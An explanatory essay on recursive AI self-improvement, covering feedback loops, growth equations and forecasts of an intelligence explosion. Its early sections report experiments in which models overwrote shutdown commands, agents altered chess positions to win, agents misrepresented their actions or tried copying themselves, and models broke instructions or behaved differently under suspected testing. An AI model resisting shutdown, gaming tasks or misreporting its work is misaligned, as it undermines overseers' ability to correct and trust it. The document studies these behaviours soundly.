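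An AI could also improve without retraining itself or changing its learned goals, by running on more chips, using better tools or rewriting the software that runs it. Salib accepts that better hardware is a comparatively safe route but says the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice. Renting chips or writing more efficient code wouldn't require one. A cautious AI could therefore run much faster and make many more copies of itself while it waited to solve alignment, provided the copies worked together.

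### What current models do

Researchers testing current models mostly look for resistance to shutdown or human control. In 2025, researchers gave models maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, recounts that the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after being explicitly told not to. In another experiment, AI agents played against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. Some occasionally won by altering the positions on the board, especially after researchers told them that normal play couldn't win.

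*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), which surveys tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, also describes agents that misrepresented what they were doing or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to systems pursuing a task with tools and some awareness of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. Some cases have an even simpler explanation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected models resisted shutdown because they had been given conflicting instructions, to finish their problems and to shut down.

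In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and Dung (2026) tried to avoid these difficulties by using realistic, low-stakes computer tasks. Across 1,680 runs of ten models, they checked the computer's final state to see whether the model had broken its instructions in order to do something more useful for certain goals. The eight versions of the set-up differed in, for example, how clear the instructions were, whether anyone was monitoring the model, how much breaking the rules would help, and whether an honest route was available.

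Most of the models broke instructions in this way, but rarely. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. If each model had the same number of runs, each of those two misbehaved about eight times as often as the average of the other eight. A pressure that acted equally on all capable agents would be unlikely to produce such uneven results, so training and circumstances seem to matter a great deal.

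These experiments also don't measure a desire for capability, since a model may disable a shutdown command to finish its maths without any interest in becoming better at maths. A more direct test would give an agent the chance to acquire extra computing power or retrain itself, without telling it to, and vary whether doing so would help with its task. If the agent did so mainly when it helped, across many different tasks, the case for instrumental convergence would be much stronger.

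All such results are harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 90% of the runs, researchers will see a rate of only 0.5%. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model may recognise a familiar story about a rogue machine and act it out. Tests on suspicious models are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They can still show what it is able to do, and also which changes in the set-up provoke misbehaviour, as long as those changes don't alter how suspicious it is.

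### Designs that would remove the motive

Developers could try to build systems that have no reason to seek greater capability, for example by limiting how far ahead a system cares. In Turner and colleagues' models, an agent that values only its next reward is no more likely to choose the room with more options if rewards are random. By the earlier calculation, an AI that cares only about a one-day task would never spend ten days on an upgrade. But such a system may be bad at work that requires planning, and customers want agents that can work alone for hours or days.

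Another approach is to build systems that answer questions or make predictions but don't pursue goals in the world. Gallow asks why a system that plays chess or directs air traffic would need desires at all. But people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a program carry out the answers.

A corrigible AI lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. It could have long-term goals and still accept an instruction not to improve itself. Omohundro's warning about barriers applies here, since a system that still aims to improve itself has a reason to look for a way around any rule against doing so. Corrigibility would have to be part of the system's own goals. If people asked such an AI to build a more capable one, it would have to make the successor corrigible too, which brings back the problem of trust.

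Any of these designs could reduce the danger of an AI that improves itself against its owners' wishes, but none would stop the owners from using their AI to build something more capable. A research manager could divide the development of a new model into thousands of short tasks and give each to a system that has no goal beyond finishing it.

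## Through which feedback loops could AI speed up its own development?

AI can speed up its own development by making the next system better or by letting a company run more systems at once. Either gain takes time to speed up research, because engineers must first train a model or a factory must make chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that only part of a gain may lead to faster research.

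A loop's generation time is how long one round takes, from one improvement to the next that builds on it. Suppose each round makes research 10% more productive. After three years, a loop with three-month rounds will have made research about three times as productive, while a loop with three-year rounds will have made it only 10% more productive.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research non-profit Forethought, describes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. Other loops run through training data, revenue and the division of labour among AI agents.

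### Better software

In the software loop, AI finds a better way to train or run models, engineers use it to build a new model, and the new model looks for the next improvement. Forethought estimates that the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, is much faster. The loop uses chips and electricity but needs no new factories.

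AlphaEvolve, a Google system built on its Gemini models, is a well-documented example of AI speeding up its own development. Programmers supply a program and an automatic test that scores it. Gemini proposes changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more proposals. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system sped up one basic operation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power on average.

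AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so speeding up Gemini's training creates a feedback loop, but the gain is small, with a three-month training run finishing about a day sooner. The two Gemini figures also imply that the operation AlphaEvolve sped up took only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would save no more than that.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of its development, then progress stalls because of the parts it can't improve. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can only become twice as fast. The economists expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as it does for speed, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources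 to test.

Other companies have similar systems. Meta's KernelEvolve continuously writes optimised chip code for hundreds of models, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) reports for OpenAI that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves models to customers, which cut serving costs by 20%. Engineers can use this kind of gain as soon as they install the new code, without training another model. It lets them run more AI for the same money but doesn't make the AI more capable.

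### Better chips

AI can also help design chips that do more computing for the same money or power. A factory has to make these chips and a company has to install them before the next models can use them.

AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google built the simplified circuit into a forthcoming chip after checking that it still worked correctly. Google gives no figure for how much this improved the chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing Google's chips. In two days, it found better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

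It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. According to figures published by OpenAI, the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per watt as the commercial systems it was compared with in tests on three public models. OpenAI says its models sped up parts of the design process, which took nine months from the initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished plans to the factory. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives a normal time of 18 to 24 months, but notes that OpenAI's partner Broadcom also saves time by reusing parts of earlier designs. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first staff in mid-2024, which would make the project only a little faster than usual.

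Faster design can shorten only part of the schedule. OpenAI plans to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, about two and a half years after work on it began. If AI had halved the 16 months of design, the project would still have taken almost two years.

Companies can overlap rounds of chip design, but then each generation benefits less from the one before. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI is well into designing a second chip and has begun planning a third. Models running on the first chip, Jalapeño, will therefore arrive too late to help with much of the second's design. Jalapeño also isn't designed for training new models, so it will mainly contribute by running more copies of existing ones.

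### More chips

In the chip production loop, robots build and run chip factories and mine the raw materials. The extra chips train and run better AI, which designs better robots. Forethought expects this loop to be the slowest because a new factory takes years to build.

Nobody has yet built a chip factory this way. The closest examples are engineering work done on computers. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing run several times as fast, but people still have to build the factory.

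*Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains why extra chips would be unusually valuable if AI could do all the work. With twice as many chips, a company can run twice as many copies of a model. It can also put twice as much computation into training the model, which makes every copy more productive. If output rises in proportion to both, doubling the chips quadruples the output. This can't go on indefinitely, because beyond some point extra training no longer makes the copies much better at a given task.

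### Better training data

A model can also produce better training data for its successor. Forethought counts this as part of the software loop, but it can work even if nobody changes the code.

AlphaZero, the game-playing program mentioned earlier, improved through a feedback loop. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program used the suggestions to look further ahead, which usually found better moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search. The next search started from a stronger network, so it found better moves again.

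Language models can improve in a similar way. Suppose a model solves a hard maths problem on 20% of its attempts. In ten independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of being right at least once. A program that can recognise the correct answer can add it to the next model's training data. That model may solve the problem at the first attempt and be ready for harder ones. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes this use of extra computing power to produce training data.

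Without a reliable check, 80% of the answers in this example would be wrong, and the next model would learn from them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, finds that training on a model's own output works for code and mathematics, where programs can check answers, but degrades where they can't.

AI systems can also pass on useful work without any training. Once one system has written a proof, a software tool or a set of notes, others can use it immediately.

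### More revenue

Better AI attracts more customers, and their money buys chips and data for the next generation of AI. Friar describes this cycle as part of OpenAI's strategy. Cunningham and colleagues think the cycle is clearly under way inside AI companies, but that an economy-wide version would be slower.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

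Investors paid for part of this growth. Their money lets a company buy chips before it has earned the revenue to pay for them, but they can stop investing if they lose confidence. Some of the growth also came from companies taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. A company can't keep raising its share forever, so eventually its revenue has to pay for additional chip factories.

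### How many researchers can a stock of chips supply?

Once AI can do a researcher's job, every chip that runs AI is a potential source of research labour. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated how much human work OpenAI's chips could replace when they ran GPT-5 in 2025, on tasks the model could already do:

1. The chips that OpenAI used for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations a day.
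2. GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, a word or part of a word. Combining this with data on how much people used the model, Epoch AI arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day.
3. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers.
4. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A day's work would then need 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

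Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The same method works for researchers:

number of researchers = *C* / (*f* × *w*)

Chips that can perform *C* operations a day could do the daily work of *C*/(*fw*) researchers, where *f* is the number of operations per token and *w* is the number of tokens needed for one researcher's daily work. With 10²⁵ operations a day, 500 billion operations per token and 2 million tokens per working day, the chips could do the work of 10 million researchers.

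Halving either *f* or *w* doubles the number of researchers. If OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs came entirely from a lower *f*, the same chips could run 12.5 million researchers instead of 10 million. Adding chips also raises the number. According to *Data Insights*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate and *w* stayed the same, 10 million researchers would become 46 million within a year.

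However, *w* may change. GovAI points out that if better performance requires more computation per task, a company can run fewer copies at once. If the first AI able to do the whole job needs 20 million tokens for a day's research, the number of researchers falls from 10 million to 1 million.

Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from how many tokens they assume an hour of human work takes. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run about 200 million AI researchers, or 100 million if half the chips are reserved for experiments. He assumes 6,000 tokens per hour of human thought. If he had instead used the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used for an hour's work, his estimate of 200 million would fall to roughly 1 to 10 million.

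Even the low figures are large compared with today's workforce. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000. If a company could run 1 million digital researchers but used nine-tenths of that capacity to serve customers, it would still have 100,000 left for research, although they would need more chips to run their experiments.

A company can also run fewer copies of an AI at higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate that 125 copies can be replaced with one that runs 25 times as fast. This gives up four-fifths of the total output, but it can be worthwhile when each step of a project depends on the one before.

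### Many agents working together

Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence made up of many human-level systems to a research institution, which can solve problems that no single scholar could. They describe two ways to organise such a group. An AI chief executive could communicate directly with every member, which would remove most layers of management. Alternatively, agents could trade services in a market, where prices would direct each task to whichever agent does it best.

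The 50,000 experts in DeepMind's test for superintelligence would do 500,000 years of work in ten years. Ten million AI researchers working at human speed could match that in 18 days through numbers alone, but only if they could divide the work perfectly. If a tenth of the ten-year schedule must be done in sequence, the project takes at least a year, however many researchers join it. Running those sequential steps 25 times as fast would cut that minimum to about two weeks.

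A big group of agents forms a feedback loop only if it uses what it gains from working together to become more capable again. Suppose 1,000 agents specialise and each then needs 20% less computing power. The same chips can then run 1,250 agents, which allows finer specialisation and further savings. Human societies grew more capable in this way. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also needed to farm or hunt for his food.

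There is no clear example of this loop in AI yet. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel, but that their specialisation is superficial because the members are usually the same general model with different instructions.

### How the loops combine

Genewein and colleagues sort recursive improvement into three forms, which they compare to human evolution:

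- **Genetic** improvement changes the design of an AI system, including its code and its chips, much as genes shape a brain. It covers the software and chip technology loops.
- **Memetic** improvement passes on knowledge, as human culture does through books and tools. It covers the data loop.
- **Cooperative** improvement comes from the division of labour.

Human genes change slowly, so most of our recent progress has come from culture and cooperation. Engineers can rewrite an AI system's code in a day, so the equivalent of genetic improvement may matter much more for AI. Building or buying more chips is not one of these three forms of improvement, but it makes all of them more powerful.

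Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip technology and finally chip production. AI companies can observe their own programmers and collect training data from their work. But chip engineers work at other companies and pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and testing their ideas takes physical experiments. Chip production also requires advanced robots.

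Each loop can add to the ones already running. A chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt, combined with software that needs 20% less computation, gives almost 1.9 times as much work for the same electricity. An intelligence explosion could come from software alone, from software and better chips, or from all three of Forethought's loops together. Forethought also considers it plausible that software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and that the chip loops later drive a more gradual rise.

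The table lists the loops roughly from fastest to slowest, except for the division of labour, whose speed nobody knows. The time given for one round of the revenue loop is a rough guess.

| Loop | Time for one round | What it depends on | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months for a new model, less for fine-tuning or new serving code | Chips and electricity for experiments and training | AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
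| Training data | Months for a new model, minutes for reusable notes and tools | Computing power and reliable checks on answers | AlphaZero learned from its own searches |
| Revenue | Perhaps a year or more | Customers, investors and a supply of chips | OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years |
| Chip technology | Many months to several years | Physical tests and factories that can make the new design | Google built a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve into a chip |
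| Chip production | Years | Robots, raw materials, energy and new factories | None yet |
| Division of labour | Unknown | Chips for many agents and real specialisation | None yet |

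## How strong must the feedback be for progress to accelerate?

Any of these loops can run for years without accelerating progress. Better AI supplies more research effort, but each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next discovery takes more work. Progress speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the effort each new improvement requires. Economists have modelled this balance for technology in general since the 1990s, and most forecasts of an intelligence explosion use a version of their equation.

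### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. Here ^ means "to the power of":

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI it usually stands for the efficiency of software, so *A* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is.
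- λ measures how much it helps to add researchers. People who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is normally below 1. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team whose technology is already four times as good improves it at only half the percentage rate.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives growth as a percentage rate:

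growth rate = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University describes how Jones reconciled this with the steady growth of real economies: better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

### When AI does the research

AI could make the supply of researchers grow much faster than any human population. Suppose AI can do all the work of AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With *C* for computing power, research labour is

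*L* = *C* × *A*

Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec took this step long ago, in models where AI researchers speed up the development of computers. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

With chips held fixed, only *A* changes. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, software keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, although in this model growth never stops.

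Researchers usually write the condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. They call *r* the returns to research, meaning the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord uses the same letter for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, for example, *r* is 2.4 on the usual definition and 1.35 on Ord's. From here on, *r* means λ/β.

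Each time software doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6.4 months |
| The doubling ten after the first | 3 months | 12 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 3.7 years | 7 years |

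Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so both cases involve a great deal of progress. They are also hard to tell apart early on, since the second doublings differ by less than a month.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simpler illustration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run two such researchers, and four after the next doubling. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one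 before.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) collects evidence that research gets harder. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, according to a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that Thorstad cites.

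This is weaker evidence against acceleration than it sounds, because *r* also depends on how much the extra effort achieved. Over those 43 years, effort doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so *r* was around 5. That is far above the threshold, even though chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip progress didn't accelerate, because extra transistors didn't do the work of chip engineers.

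The same division works for software. If both quantities grow steadily,

*r* = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The table lists the estimates that Eth and Davidson gathered. Davidson made the two hardware estimates. Most of the software estimates come from Epoch AI, where Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied how research effort turns into better algorithms.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
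|---|---|
| Computer hardware, long-run | about 7 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Some of these estimates are very rough. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by 7%, the approximate yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Image recognition has the best data, but even there the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress might or might not accelerate.

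These estimates come from fields other than the development of modern language models, so Eth and Davidson adjust them. They first raise them to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because the image-recognition figure covers only more efficient training and leaves out new abilities and later improvements such as fine-tuning. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips would not.

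The count of researchers also doesn't show whether the average researcher became better or worse. And the equation depends on how efficiently a company can run AI researchers, while the image-recognition study measured how efficiently people could train a model. Training and running efficiency tend to improve together, but not necessarily at the same rate.

Davidson and Tom Houlden make the adjustments step by step in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

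1. They start with 1.4, the estimate for image recognition.
2. They double it to 2.8, because a company can use more efficient training to build a more capable model, which they think is worth more than extra copies of the old one.
3. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
4. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing.
5. They lower it to 1.7 because some past discoveries were easy ones that only became possible on much bigger computers.
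6. They lower it to 1.2 because people and earlier AI will already have found many of the best ideas.

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so 0.4 to 1.2 is as likely as 1.2 to 3.6. About 60% of the probability lies above 1, which gives their 60% chance of initial acceleration. Without the last step, the method would give about 74%. A median of 0.9 instead of 1.2 would give about 45%. The evidence supports taking acceleration seriously, but the exact probability depends mostly on judgements about the adjustments.

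Any estimate of *r* is also temporary, because software can only get so much out of a fixed set of chips, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. An explosion that starts with *r* at 2 will end once *r* drops below 1, and how much AI improves before then depends on how far the software is from that hardware limit.

### Before AI can do everything

The condition *r* > 1 applies only when AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, better software adds less to the total effort. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, in which progress accelerates if

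*r* × *a* × *b* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and *b* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Economists call such numbers elasticities.

Suppose *r* is 2, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8. Their product is 0.8, so progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration even though *r* is well above 1. If AI takes over more of the work and *a* rises above 0.625, the product passes 1. This is one reason progress could start to sustain its own acceleration before AI has automated every research task, without any sudden breakthrough.

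Using existing data, the economists estimate that for progress to accelerate, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though it has been rising.

Feedback loops can also reach the threshold together when none is strong enough alone. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out the condition for a network of loops. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by adding the strength of the software loop to the strengths of two economic loops. In one, higher output pays for more training and data, and in the other, for more computing power for research. If the three strengths are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. However, the economic loops take longer to complete a cycle, so this acceleration could be slow at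 first.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes how improvements that spread between companies can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. A company that measures only its own feedback loop could therefore underestimate the total feedback across the industry.

### Can enough weak researchers replace a great one?

Writing *L* = *C* × *A* assumes that enough copies can supply any amount of research labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That is hard to believe, because a thousand students can run a thousand experiments and may still all miss the idea that matters.

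The paper therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, doubling its efficiency doubles the labour it provides for those tasks but adds none for the other 20%.

Ord agrees that the standard model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, but he thinks it may set a lower limit on what could happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was the better use of its time. This follows only if the copies can already do the whole job. Until then, the objection about students is stronger, and the model probably overstates what extra copies can achieve.

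### How fast do the simulations go?

After AI takes over research, *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the pace also depends on how fast progress is at the start. Suppose software efficiency first doubles in a month. With *r* at 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but the five doublings still make software about 30 times as efficient in under a year. With *r* at 3, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

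Davidson and Houlden simulated many combinations of these quantities. Their scenario starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody slows the work down to check that it is safe.

Davidson and Houlden don't expect 900 times as much labour to make progress 900 times as fast. In their simplest calculation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress only 2.8 times, because the researchers duplicate work and have to share computing power. Making each one think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5 times, since faster thinking doesn't cause the same duplication. The combined speed-up is about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates between 10 and 28, though one survey had only five respondents.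 Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

They also had to guess how much further software could improve. They estimate that a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations in the brain, while training the first AI able to automate research might take 10²⁸. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They suggest AI could go further, because a human learner has a short life, sees little relevant data and can't copy knowledge from another brain. They put the total possible gain between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold, a range they call a massive uncertainty. No technology has shown gains in training efficiency anywhere near the upper end.

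The table gives their results. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from software and computing power together.

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The jump from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to the first ChatGPT took three years. A comparable jump would now start from systems that already match leading human researchers.

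In a typical run of Davidson and Houlden's model, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in labour rather than from self-reinforcement, and *r* mainly determines how long the speed lasts. They assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays there, a year brings eight years' worth of software progress, or four years' worth of progress overall, which already passes the three-year mark. With their median values, software would have to double about 20 times before its doubling time halved, even if *r* didn't fall along the way. Ten years' worth of progress in one year, however, usually requires *r* to stay high for a long time.

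This makes the three-year forecast depend less on the uncertain estimates of *r* and more on the estimate of the jump, which rests on surveys and a simple formula. The jump could also be smaller than estimated if AI speeds up research gradually and finds the easy improvements first. When Davidson and Houlden modelled a gradual build-up, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30%. They had also raised *r* and moved the limits of software further away to suit the earlier starting point, which probably explains the increase.

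The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a rival forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. It follows AI from the automation of coding, through the automation of research judgement, to superintelligence. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expect less help from AI before then. Davidson and Houlden had used their own model to estimate only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*'s median forecast.

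### Why growth need not head towards infinity

In the standard model, better software speeds up research immediately. If *r* stays above 1, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into a finite period. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, software would become infinitely efficient after about seven and a half years, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Hardly anyone thinks this would literally happen, but many have taken it as a rough description of an explosion before it reaches its limits.

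Ord shows that the asymptote depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. Real feedback comes in rounds, and each one takes time. If every round takes at least a week, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so AI's capability is finite on every date, however much the improvements grow from one round to the next.

Ord's theorem says that growth reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, two things are true:

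1. Generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds take a finite total time.
2. Capability would pass every finite level if the rounds continued forever.

Solomonoff's example satisfies both, since its doublings take 2 years, 1 year, ½ a year and so on, for a total of 4 years. But rounds can keep shrinking towards zero and still add up to an unlimited time. This happens if they take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, because the third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on.

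The size of each improvement matters less than whether the rounds get shorter. Adding the same small amount in every round produces an asymptote if the rounds shorten as they do in Solomonoff's example, but if all rounds take equally long, even ever-larger improvements don't produce one.

Now suppose that Solomonoff's rounds can't become shorter than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, and every later one also takes ¼ of a year. Computers are 16 times as fast after 3¾ years, and their speed then multiplies by 16 every year. Ten years after the start, they are about 500 million times as fast, but their speed never becomes infinite.

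Ord expects AI to follow a similar path. Progress would start at the pace set by human researchers and speed up as AI shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would settle into very fast but steady exponential growth, then level off near some limit. Some rounds can take seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the program that manages its tools, but Ord thinks these rounds would soon run out of improvements while the underlying model stayed the same.

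Under the theorem, growth can still accelerate when rounds have a fixed length and *r* is above 1, because each round brings a bigger percentage gain than the last. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Progress could also be hard to control without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and kept it at that speed, the world would get ten years of progress every year.

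Eth and Davidson think companies could keep shortening the rounds for a while by using some of each efficiency gain to train faster. If a new method makes training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, and it barely changed the results over a single year. Companies can't keep shortening the rounds forever, so this delays Ord's limit but doesn't remove it.

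### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, a stronger claim than most of these models make. It holds that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. A model in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaching infinity at 18 months. Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that fast growth in the past isn't enough. In 1960, researchers extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the UN expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

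The population example is a good warning against extending a curve forever. It is weaker evidence against the claim that growth could accelerate for a time, since population growth accelerated for centuries before it slowed. Ord's theorem supports Thorstad on infinite growth, but Davidson and Houlden's forecast already includes a slowdown. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is therefore harder to justify against a prediction of three years' progress in one year.

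Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find, whoever is looking for them. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would slow growth substantially. But AI's research labour also compounds over those rounds, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns in their models. His examples show that ideas become harder to find (β > 0), but stopping an explosion requires β to be greater than λ.

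He also argues that a single bottleneck can limit the whole process, as in the earlier example of a project that can become at most ten times as fast while people still do a tenth of the work. This is a strong objection to claims of growth over many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one to more modest claims, because a tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress in a year. Its strength also depends on whether the slow part stays slow once large numbers of AI researchers can work on it.

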